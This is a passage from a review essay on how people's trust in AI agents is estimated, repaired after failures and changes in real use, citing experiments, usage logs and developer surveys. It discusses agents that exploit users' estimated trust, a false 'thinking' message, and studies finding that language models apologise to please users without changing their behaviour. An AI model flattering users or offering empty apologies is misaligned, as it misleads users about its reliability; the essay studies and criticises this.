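Both kinds of wrong reliance fell, which few other measures have achieved. But the AI knew how much people trusted it only because they told it after every question, and few passengers would do that for a railway company. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to infer trust from what had happened so far. One method moved its estimate a fixed share of the way towards the latest outcome:

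new estimate = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old estimate

The outcome is +1 when the AI is right and −1 when it is wrong, and r is the share. These estimates correlated at 0.43 with the trust people reported. The best of the five methods, a statistical model of how trust changes after each answer, reached 0.51. None of the five methods was better at spotting very low or very high trust than a detector that misses half of such moments and is wrong in half of its alarms.

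The fixed thresholds also don't account for how accurate the AI is. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a trust rating of 9 is reasonable, and having the AI argue against its own advice could do harm. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that a better system would compare the user's trust with the AI's performance.

### The risk of manipulation

A company that knows how much a user trusts its agent could use that knowledge against her. The railway's agent might recommend the £50 ticket only to travellers who trust it enough not to check, and use its best arguments on those who hesitate.

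Some of the measures in these experiments could become manipulative with little change. A high accuracy figure made people follow a model that was no better than the one other groups saw. A slider that apparently did nothing made people think better of an assistant that was wrong half the time. The message that the AI was thinking was false, since it did no extra reasoning during those ten seconds. Kocielnik and colleagues expected deception to work poorly for software because continued use would reveal how well it performs, but this protects only users who find out whether the answers were right.

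Freel and colleagues warn about the ordering of outputs, which can persuade users to trust an agent more without making their trust better matched to its accuracy. A company that saves its agent's best answers for the end of a session gives users no new information about accuracy, and the tactic works only because they give the ending too much weight. An honest warning or a reliable confidence score can also change how much users trust the agent, but it does so by giving them evidence they can use to reject bad advice.

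Srinivasan and Thomason say that designers should not use such methods to mislead people, and that they should follow the ethical standards where users live and tell users that the system is modelling their trust. They did not test whether the method still works once people know about it. A user who realises that a low rating brings more arguments for the AI's answer might change her ratings.

Disclosure also doesn't settle who decides which mistakes matter most. Srinivasan and Thomason add the two error rates together, weighting them equally, but point out that a company selling an assistant to doctors might worry more about over-reliance because of its legal liability. A shop might worry more about customers who ignore its recommendations. In both cases, the company's priorities may differ from the user's.

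Adapting the help also means withholding some of it. For the same diagnosis, a doctor whose trust is 9 would see reasons for doubt, but a colleague whose trust is 7 would not. Srinivasan and Thomason accept that this selective openness will not suit every setting, and they mention systems that give more details when the user asks. If the railway's agent worked that way, any traveller could ask to see the case against the £50 ticket, whatever the agent's estimate of her trust.

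## Experiments on repairing trust after a failure

Even a user who expects mistakes may lose trust in an agent when it makes one. Suppose a railway's chat agent tells a traveller that the 9.14 to York carries bicycles, but the guard refuses to let hers aboard. If she complains to the agent that evening, it can try to win back her trust. Esterwood and Robert (2022) define trust repair as an effort to restore trust after a real or perceived violation, and say that it usually takes the form of an apology, denial, explanation or promise.

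### What each kind of repair claims

The University of Michigan School of Information describes an experiment in which 164 people checked the work of a robot loading boxes onto a conveyor belt. The robot sometimes picked the wrong box and then gave one of four short messages. The table shows those messages adapted to the railway.

| Strategy | What the agent might write | Claim about the cause | Claim about the next time |
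|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I sent you to the wrong train." | The agent was at fault | None, though regret suggests it will try to do better |
| Denial | "My answer was right, so something else went wrong." | The agent was not at fault | It is as reliable as before |
| Explanation | "I read the weekday timetable instead of Sunday's." | A particular fault | Depends on whether that fault will return |
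| Promise | "I'll get it right next time." | Often none | Another failure is less likely |

*A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020), which concerns trust between people, proposes that a repair works by making the cause of the failure seem unlikely to return. By that account, an explanation can reduce trust if it suggests that the failure will recur. For example, a traveller may forgive an agent for misreading one timetable, but she has good reason to avoid it if it explains that it often confuses Sundays with weekdays.

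Repairing trust may also be harder than winning it. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* argues that people often trust a newcomer until they have a reason not to, but once their trust is violated, they have bad feelings and fear further harm.

Real messages often combine several repair strategies. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology, including an explanation and a promise. What one experiment calls an apology may therefore include a promise, which another experiment treats as a separate strategy. This could be one reason the results vary. In *Having The Right Attitude* (2022), Esterwood and Robert counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it did not. They later combined 22 studies that had compared repair with no repair and, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots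 struggle to repair broken human trust*, again found that apologies do not always work.

### Apology and denial

The best response to a failure may depend on whether it looks like inability or bad faith. In a 2004 experiment by Peter Kim and colleagues, participants watched a job interview with an accountant accused of filing a false tax return. They trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial if the accusation was of not knowing the tax code, but the reverse was true if it was of deliberate fraud. One possible reason is that people see a single dishonest act as strong evidence of bad character, so admitting to one damages trust.

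In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) tested whether the same holds for robots. They had 82 people play ten rounds of a shooting game against a small robot called Echo. Players could sometimes choose between a bonus that earned points and one that froze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Echo promised not to freeze the participant's ship, then froze it in the third round.

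Echo exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button in one version and cheered in the other. After the round, it either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied having pressed the button. In the next round, participants could retaliate by freezing Echo's ship, although this usually earned them fewer points than the other bonus (an average of 58 versus 90). The table shows how many retaliated.

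| How Echo presented the failure | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|
| As a mistake | 14% | 29% |
| As deliberate | 30% | 60% |

Denial roughly doubled retaliation in both versions, though each group had only about 20 people. The effect of cheering had faded by the time participants had later chances to retaliate.

The trust questionnaire after the game produced different results. When Echo had presented the failure as a mistake, participants trusted it more if it apologised (3.54 out of 7) than if it denied responsibility (2.73). When it had cheered, trust was slightly higher after a denial than after an apology, as in Kim's study, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants were also more convinced that Echo had lied when it apologised for a deliberate act than when it denied one, perhaps because by apologising it admitted breaking its promise.

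The experiment therefore supports apologising for mistakes but gives little reason to deny bad faith. Sebo and colleagues also point out that when people in Kim's research learned that someone's denial was a lie, they trusted him less than if he had apologised. A chat agent that denies a mistake runs that risk whenever its earlier answer is still on the screen. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a robot's denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, whether it had failed in competence or integrity.

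### When the agent should speak

An agent that makes a mistake might do better to wait before apologising, though people usually apologise soon afterwards. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), participants followed a robot through a simulated office to a meeting room, by either a direct route or a detour. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to leave. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit or follow a sign to another exit about as far away.

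In the emergency, 71% of participants followed the robot if it had earlier taken the direct route, compared with 24% if it had taken the detour. An apology or promise immediately after the detour did not significantly increase that share, but the same messages during the emergency raised it to about the level of the robot that had never erred. In *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, Nayyar and Wagner (2018) report that 40% followed the robot after an early message and 79% after a late one.

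Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" is weak because there may never be a next time, whereas a promise about "this time" concerns a choice the person is making now. Their evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies, because early and late apologies did not differ significantly.

Nayyar and Wagner repeated the experiment and found an even larger gap, with 23% of participants following the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one. But when they removed the emergency, the figures were 42% and 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. Late messages may work mainly under time pressure, when people base their decisions on whatever they notice.

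Both studies excluded participants who could not recall the robot's message (29% in the original experiment and over two-fifths in the repeat), which may have exaggerated the gap. In the repeat, the late message stayed visible as long as the robot was in view, so people who followed the robot had longer to read it and were probably more likely to remember it and be counted. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because 68% still followed the robot when the late message disappeared after five seconds.

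An agent can also explain a failure as it happens. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused to help with a fire. It told half the players only that it was busy, and the other half that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions, it became available again after 30 seconds.

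| Trust, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial fall in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. Players who knew the reason may have seen the robot's later help as a sign that it had been on their side all along. A longer questionnaire gives this result less support. Scores on it fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and 5.8 points with it. Only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same.

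### Repeated failures and broken promises

Verbal repairs are less effective when the failure is repeated. Esterwood and Robert's *Three strikes and you are out!* (2023) tested all four strategies with 240 people and a robot that made three mistakes. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, none of the strategies fully restored trust after the third mistake. Webb and colleagues note that the robot may have failed again before trust had time to recover.

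It may also be reasonable for trust to recover only partly. Three failures in a row would lower the commuter's belief in her agent from 0.80 to 0.50, and an apology after each failure gives her no reason to raise it again. Esterwood told the World Economic Forum (2023) that a robot should be sure it has mastered a task before it tries to repair trust, because otherwise it may lose that trust for good.

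Promising to improve is especially risky. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues studied apologies with added promises or warnings from a robot that failed repeatedly. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) report in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* that Nesset found trust fell further when a robot promised to improve and then failed again than when it had not responded to its failure.

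Raised expectations can explain a larger fall in trust. Suppose a traveller thinks an agent is right 95% of the time if its fault is fixed and 40% of the time if it is not. She puts the chance that the fault is fixed at 50% if the agent says nothing and at 80% if it promises to do better.

| | Silence | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy before the next answer | 68% | 84% |
| Expected accuracy after another failure | 44% | 54% |
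| Fall | 23 points | 30 points |

The user's trust falls by more after the promise, but it still ends higher than if the agent had said nothing. The promise leaves her with less trust than silence would only if she also learns something bad about the agent when it breaks the promise. She might conclude that the agent cannot tell whether it has improved, or that it will say anything to keep her as a customer. Either conclusion also gives her less reason to believe its next promise.

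### Repeating a failure and recognising it

Tabatabaei and colleagues studied whether people mind a repeated failure less than a series of different ones. Fifty-four people each solved six shape puzzles with a real robot, which failed on the second, fourth and sixth. Each time, it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if holding it. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw each failure once.

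Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. From then on, it did not differ significantly between people who saw the same failure repeatedly and people who saw different ones. After two failures, people who had seen different ones rated the robot as less intelligent, but this difference disappeared after the third. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people attribute a repeated failure to one faulty part but take varied failures as a sign that the whole system is unreliable. This is plausible, but a brief difference on one of two measures is weak support for it, especially since only six people saw each type of repeated failure.

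The robot's response to its failures had a clearer effect on trust. Sometimes it carried on as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the participant to fix any problem. Sometimes it named the fault, apologised and, where necessary, corrected it. After a misplaced or dropped piece, participants trusted the robot significantly more if it acknowledged a problem. They did not trust it significantly more when it named and corrected the fault than when it only said that something might have gone wrong and asked for help.

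A robot that detects and acknowledges its errors can tell the person working with it when to step in, so that person doesn't have to check everything. One participant whose robot had said nothing felt "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". Some participants disliked the vague admission, however, because they thought the robot should have found and fixed the problem itself.

Acknowledging the freeze made no significant difference. Many participants thought the robot was just processing, and there was nothing for them to fix. An apology may draw attention to a failure that people would otherwise overlook, so an agent that apologises for every short delay could seem less reliable.

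### Good performance as repair

An agent can also repair trust without words, by doing the task properly. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored trust better than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far success alone could restore people's belief in a robot.

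In one experiment, 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. Each participant started with $10. Before each of three videos, they bet $2 on either the robot or a fair coin, and lost the money if their choice failed. They also rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score for perceived reliability, from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

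In the first video, one group saw the robot succeed immediately, five groups saw it fail, and another five saw the same failures followed by a success. Everyone then watched two videos of the robot succeeding. After the last one, they chose between the robot and the coin once more, with no money at stake.

Violette and colleagues took their types of failure from research on human error. In a slip, the plan is right but the action goes wrong. In the experiment, the robot's gripper stayed shut and pushed the bottle. In a lapse, the plan gets lost partway, so the arm reached the bottle and froze for 15 seconds. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. The robot made one of three mistakes: it put a reusable thermos in the bin, a stapler in the bin, or a marker pen in a mug. The table shows how much the average score changed after the first video.

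| What happened in the first video | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: pen in the mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | – | +1.31 |

Of the five types of failure, mistakes did the least harm and slips the most. The evidence for this ranking is only suggestive, because each average has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.9 points. The planned test for differences between the five types gave p = 0.034, which rose to 0.068 after correction for multiple tests.

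The ranking makes sense because a robot that carries a stapler smoothly to the bin has shown that it can grip, lift and drop an object, while one that can't open its gripper hasn't. The thermos video may have done no harm partly because 42% of the people who saw it thought the robot had completed its task.

When the robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, scores rose about as much as after an immediate success. Participants were betting on whether the bottle would end up in the bin, so they had little reason to mark the robot down for a failed first attempt. A user who also cares about speed might be less forgiving.

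The two later successes restored most of the trust lost after a failure. Afterward, 95% of participants chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5, and every group's average was higher than before the first video. But people who had seen a failure without an immediate success still scored the robot lower, at 3.88 compared with 4.58 for everyone else. The true gap may be larger, because many people were already close to the maximum score of 5.

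An unbiased learner would also show some remaining gap. The commuter, who starts at 0.80, would end at 0.75 after one failure and two successes, and at 0.88 after three successes. With the failure, she would finish below her starting point, while Violette's participants finished above theirs. An unbiased learner who sees one failure and two successes finishes above her starting point only if she starts below two-thirds, the success rate she sees. The participants' scores can't be converted into probabilities, so it is unclear whether they forgave the robot too easily or had expected little of it.

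The bets are a limited measure of trust. Someone whose belief in the robot falls from 95% to 60% should still prefer it to a coin flip, so most of the detail in the scores comes from the confidence ratings, where participants had nothing at stake. Participants also saw both later successes whichever way they bet, whereas a commuter who has gone back to her printed timetable would miss them.

In regular use, trust can recover even if the agent doesn't improve. In a study by Kahr and colleagues, described by Tabatabaei and colleagues, logistics professionals came to trust an AI planning system more over time, although it remained imperfect. The planners learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections, and knowing where it would go wrong was apparently enough to make it useful to them.

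### Whether repair should work

Restoring trust in an agent that will fail again harms the user. Robinette's robot had shown no sign of improvement when its late apology persuaded people to follow it. Telling people that its exit was closer also worked, although the two exits were about equally far away and participants had no time to check. In a real fire, a robot that navigates poorly would be more dangerous if it persuaded people to follow it than if it stayed silent.

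An apology should change a user's belief only if agents that have improved are more likely to apologise than agents that have not. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 50% chance that the railway agent's fault has been fixed. If the agent apologises after every complaint, its apology should leave her estimate at 50%. A correct diagnosis can be better evidence. If the agent could name the true cause 80% of the time when the company had fixed the fault, but only 20% of the time when it had not, hearing the true cause should raise her estimate to 80%. However, she would have to know that the diagnosis was correct, and a language model can also produce a plausible diagnosis that is wrong.

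Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, cite research showing that language models often apologise or reverse a stated position to satisfy a user, without any deeper change. To find out whether a model's apology predicts its behaviour, Ufeoshi and colleagues had four models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect, against copies of themselves. In one version, each player receives 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives none and the other receives 10.

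The researchers told each model how the previous round had supposedly gone and asked whether it wanted to apologise. Both players then saw any apologies and chose their next moves. In a second experiment, a model that apologised could also take over some of its opponent's penalty points as compensation. The table covers cases where the model had defected while its opponent cooperated.

| Model | Cooperated after an apology that cost nothing | Paid compensation when it could | Cooperated after paying |
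|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 14 of 30 times | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 8 of 30 times | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 29 of 30 times | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 30 of 30 times | 60% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising for a defection. But they apologised after almost every defection, so their apologies did not help predict which defections they would repeat. Claude's apologies were more informative, because in the first experiment it cooperated only 41% of the time after defecting without apologising.

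Mistral was sometimes less likely to cooperate when it apologised. After rounds in which both players had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% if it did not. Compensation was not a reliable sign of cooperation either, since Mistral paid every time and still defected in 40% of the cases in the table.

The models chose whether to apologise, so the experiment can't show that apologising changed what they did next. Someone deciding whether to believe an apology only needs to know how often cooperation follows. But the models were playing against copies of themselves in an artificial game, and may behave differently towards people. Some of the mismatches may also have come from confusion, since Claude sometimes proposed that both players choose the option that meant defection and called this cooperating.

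The game also involves a choice that the model can change in the next round. But a chat agent that misreads Sunday timetables may keep misreading them, however it words its apology, until the company corrects the fault. The traveller can check whether it still makes the mistake by asking about a Sunday train whose bicycle rules she already knows.

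## Evidence from real use: field experiments, usage logs, interviews and surveys

People who use an AI agent in daily life can stop using it after it makes a mistake, which most participants in experiments can't do. A traveller whose agent has misread a Sunday timetable, for example, might check whether it still makes that error, or might stop using it. Evidence from real use can therefore show whether people leave, but it seldom shows why, because those who leave stop producing records.

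### A parenting chatbot that misread the question

Dreyfuss and Raux came closest to testing whether one kind of misunderstanding drives people away. Their field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData, a parenting website created by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the one a parent asks and shows its answer, which the website's staff have checked. If it picks the wrong question, the parent gets good advice about something else.

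Suppose a parent asks Dewey which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about whether to fit the seat in the front or the back is useless, but a person might have misunderstood the question in the same way. An answer about brands of baby food seems absurd. Both errors come from the same faulty matching, but human projection predicts that the absurd answer will reduce the parent's trust in Dewey more.

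To test this, the researchers searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs in which two parents asked the same thing and Dewey misunderstood both. Other parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to make the same mistake. The researchers kept five pairs in which the answers were equally useless but one misunderstanding was clearly more reasonable than the other.

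In the summer of 2024, 905 Americans who were parents, expecting a child or hoping to have one each read five conversations. The first three contained useful answers and were the same for everyone. The last two contained useless answers, with 451 participants seeing reasonable misunderstandings and the other 454 seeing unreasonable ones. Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a list of more than 500 parenting articles. The researchers also checked who asked Dewey a question in the next three weeks.

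| | After reasonable errors | After unreasonable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the link to Dewey | 49% | 39% |
| Later asked Dewey a question | 3.3% (about 15 people) | 1.3% (about 6 people) |

Participants' trust in Dewey fell 75% further after unreasonable errors than after reasonable ones, and their estimates of its accuracy fell 80% further. The researchers assigned the errors at random, so the difference in how people chose between the links is good evidence that the kind of error matters.

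The evidence on later use is much weaker. If one more person in the unreasonable group had asked Dewey a question, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The researchers also identified returning participants by their internet address, so they would have missed someone who took part at home and used Dewey at work.

Every participant saw two errors, so the experiment can't show the effect of an error compared with no error. It also provides little evidence about bad first impressions, because three good answers came before the errors. Participants chose a link straight after the errors, when a recency effect would be strongest. They were also reading other people's conversations. A parent whose own question went unanswered might be more annoyed, but she could also rephrase it, as the traveller did when she asked about bicycles.

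This result agrees with Dreyfuss and Raux's laboratory finding that failures on easy problems lower people's estimates more than failures on hard ones. It is clearer than the result of Anthis and colleagues, who found no significant difference between errors on simple and complex diagrams. The results may differ because answering a question about car seats with advice about baby food is much stranger than making a mistake in a simple diagram.

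The participants' reaction may also have been unhelpful to them, because parents rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful and those who turned away gave up a good source of advice. An absurd answer is also easy to reject, whereas a parent might act on a plausible answer to a slightly different question.

Dreyfuss and Raux had records of about 30,000 conversations with Dewey, but the records included nothing about users beyond their questions. The researchers could not tell whether a parent who got a bad answer ever came back, so they ran an experiment.

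### Retreating to simple commands

After an agent fails, people may keep using it but stop relying on it for most things. Some of the earliest evidence comes from voice assistants such as Apple's Siri. Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 users and found a wide gap between what they expected of their assistants and what they experienced. After early failures with more ambitious requests, users fell back on a few simple commands they knew would work.

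In *What can I help you with?*, Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues (2017) studied people who had tried a voice assistant and chosen not to use it regularly. In one survey from around that time, 98% of iPhone users had tried Siri, but 70% used it only rarely or occasionally.

Falling back on simple commands can reflect well-calibrated trust. Someone whose assistant sets alarms reliably but garbles messages is right to use it for alarms and type her own messages. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has become more specific. But she may keep the habit after the assistant improves, as in Gans's abstention trap, because she no longer gives it harder tasks and so doesn't see the improvement.

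Interviews can reveal behaviour that an experiment with fixed tasks would miss. They are weaker evidence of what caused that behaviour, because people have to remember why they changed their habits, perhaps years later. Someone who blames the change on an assistant's mistakes may also have felt foolish talking to a phone in public. The assistants of 2016 understood far less than current ones, so these failures are mainly of historical interest.

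In more recent studies, programmers respond differently, by continuing to give the agent demanding work but watching it closely. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 developers with at least three years' professional experience as they used agents on their own projects and thought aloud. The developers kept control of the work rather than *vibe coding*, a popular name for letting an AI write software without paying much attention to the code.

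*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 57% of developers watched an agent's output and stepped in when necessary. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), and 51% had stepped in because it changed more than they had asked. Many wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical code (65%) or when their instructions were ambiguous (57%).

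People may keep using an agent that misunderstands them if they can catch the mistake early and correct it. Developers can read the code as the agent writes it, whereas Siri users often had to start again. How much freedom developers gave agents also varied much more between people than between kinds of work. This fits Hoff and Bashir's idea of dispositional trust, although differences in skill or employers' rules could produce the same pattern.

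Both studies describe people who were still using agents, so a developer who tried one, got a bad result and never opened it again would not appear in the observations.

### How supervision changes with experience

Usage logs record what people did, so they don't rely on people's memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could change the settings to approve every action automatically. They could also interrupt the agent at any point while it was working.

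| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with everything approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often and also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic suggests that they had changed how they supervised it. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but once she turns on automatic approval, she has to interrupt the agent instead. More interruptions therefore don't necessarily mean less trust.

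The reasons for interrupting support this reading. In 32% of cases, users wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users already had enough help to carry on alone. However, Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations to check.

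Anthropic points out that experienced users may also have interrupted more because they attempted harder tasks. The change in approvals may be partly due to the default setting, since everyone began with manual approval and some users needed time to find the alternative.

#### Learning or leaving

Automatic approval may also have risen because cautious users left. Anthropic grouped sessions by how much experience the user had, so the experienced group contains only people who stayed. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 approve everything automatically while 80 approve each action by hand. If 50 of the cautious users quit and nobody else changes their habits, 20 of the remaining 50 approve everything automatically. The share doubles from 20% to 40%, as in Anthropic's data, although nobody has learned to trust the agent more.

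The most experienced users in these data were unusual. Automatic approval passed 40% among people who had used Claude Code for 750 sessions. The analysis covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day. People who disliked the agent and quit after a week would not be in this group.

Researchers could separate the effect of people learning from the effect of people leaving by comparing the early and late sessions of the same people. They could also check whether people who left had seen more failures in their last few sessions than people who stayed. Even if they had, the failures might not be why they left, since people who bring harder problems will see more failures and may also have other reasons to leave.

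Changes in the agent also make it harder to tell why people intervene less. Between August and December, the number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may intervene less because they are calibrating their trust to a better agent, or out of habit, in which case they may be relying on it too much.

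Approvals can also be weak evidence of trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, probably often without reading them. Because auto mode is now the default, later logs will be weaker evidence of what users choose for themselves.

#### Following the same reviewers

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed the same people over time as they reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) written by coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. A human reviewer can approve a pull request, ask for changes or just comment. The researchers analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people over seven months in 2025, and put each person's reviews in chronological order.

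| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The researchers split each person's reviews in half and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. About 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Each reviewer appears in both halves, so the rise can't be due to dissatisfied reviewers leaving.

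The rise may not apply to all reviewers, because the analysis left out 84% of the 2,494 in the full data set, those who had reviewed fewer than ten of the agents' pull requests. Some of them probably just received few, but others may have seen poor code and refused to look at more. The study covers only people who kept reviewing the agents' work, so it doesn't measure how many stopped after a bad start.

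In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Approval of the agents' pull requests started lower, at 30.7%, but by June it was 10 points higher than approval of people's.

Reviewers may have become more approving because the agents improved, since all four main agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues tried to test this by comparing the effects of each reviewer's experience and the calendar date, and found that experience predicted approval much better. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, so the two effects are hard to separate. The researchers did not measure code quality directly, and they acknowledge that better code would make the extra approvals reasonable.

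The researchers nevertheless favour habituation, in which people check less carefully after a run of good experiences. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because comments often explain what needs fixing, so a reviewer who finds less to fix will write fewer, however carefully she reads. Reviews also came later, after a median of 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, but the researchers could not tell how much of that time people spent reading. A better test would be to count the faults in approved code, since more faults in later approvals than in earlier ones would mean that reviewers had become careless.

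The rise in approvals seems to conflict with the experiments of Jones and colleagues, in which people readily accepted a chatbot's advice at first and lost trust mainly when they saw it err. But the two groups had different tasks. Jones's participants answered difficult questions that they were often unsure about, while reviewers look for faults in work they can inspect and test. The rise resembles Kahr and colleagues' finding that logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect planning system as they learned where it went wrong.

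This pattern may also be limited to software. Anthropic notes that programmers can test an agent's code before they release it. In law or medicine, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, so people might be slower to give agents more freedom.

### Why developers use tools they distrust

Logs show how much users rely on an agent but not what they think of it, which researchers can ask them directly in surveys. The longest survey series on developers comes from Stack Overflow, a website where they ask and answer technical questions. Its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

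Developers came to trust AI tools less even as they used them more. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), the share of developers who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 40% to 29%, and the share with a favourable view of them fell from 72% to 60%. (Other published figures for trust in 2025 are slightly higher, at 31% and 33%.) About 46% actively distrusted the tools' accuracy. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports the same pattern among more than 49,000 respondents.

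A smaller survey also found widespread use alongside distrust. In the 2025 annual developer survey for Solidity, a programming language used mainly for blockchain software, 88% of the 1,095 respondents used AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output.

People can have good reason to use a tool they don't trust, because a tool that often fails can still be worth using if its failures are quick to catch. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to write a piece of code herself. An agent gets it right 60% of the time, and asking it and checking the result takes her 10 minutes. If the result is wrong, she writes the code herself. On average she spends 10 minutes plus 40% of an hour, or 34 minutes, so she should use the agent every day even though she has good reason not to trust it. If asking and checking took 40 minutes, she would spend 64 minutes on average and should stop using it.

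Errors that are hard to spot are therefore especially harmful. In the 2025 survey, 66% of respondents said they had trouble with AI answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took them longer. The kind of absurd error that puts a parent off Dewey would do a programmer little harm if it stopped her software from running, because she would notice it right away.

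People may also have little choice about using an AI tool. The developers observed in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* had adopted AI tools because their workplaces required it. Someone in that position can lose trust after an error and still use the tool just as much, whereas participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments could stop using the model and lose only its greater accuracy.

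Average trust can also fall when sceptics start using AI. Suppose 62 of 100 developers use it and 25 of those users trust it, which is 40%. If 17 sceptics then start using it because their colleagues do, the share of users who trust it falls to 25 out of 79, or 32%, although nobody has changed their mind. Most real groups of newcomers would include some people who trust the tools, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still account for part of the fall.

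#### The 2026 survey

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports a dramatic recovery in trust, with more than 87% of respondents having some trust in AI's output, compared with 31% the year before, but the two figures come from different questions. In 2025, respondents said whether they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, while in 2026 they chose a description of when they trusted the output.

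| When respondents trusted AI output in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When they could easily verify it | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12% |

The 87% includes everyone in the first four rows. A developer who trusts an AI only when she can check its work could easily have said in 2025 that she distrusted its accuracy. Favourable views are probably easier to compare, and they rose only from 60% to 62%. Trust may have recovered somewhat, but these figures don't show that it nearly tripled.

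The new question tells us more about calibration than the old one because it asks when people trust the tools, not just whether they do. Respondents' habits are consistent with their answers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. Developers mostly used AI to write code in areas they knew well (67%) and to find bugs (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems, where a mistake may reach customers before anyone notices it.

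Daily users were also more likely to view AI favourably than respondents as a whole (71% compared with 62%). Using AI often may have improved their opinion of it, or people who already liked AI may use it more. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) points out that comparing Stack Overflow's surveys from different years can't show how any one developer's views change, because each survey reaches different people. It also cites a review of 39 studies on language-model assistants and programmers' productivity, most of which did not follow people over time. Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part and mostly hear about the survey through the company's own website, blog and emails, according to Our World in Data. Developers who now get their answers from AI may visit the site less and so be less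 likely to respond.

The surveys are consistent with Patton and Wickens's finding that trust and use are only weakly related across people. They can't show whether a particular error lowers trust, because they don't record which errors each respondent saw or when.

### How impressions of a companion change over weeks

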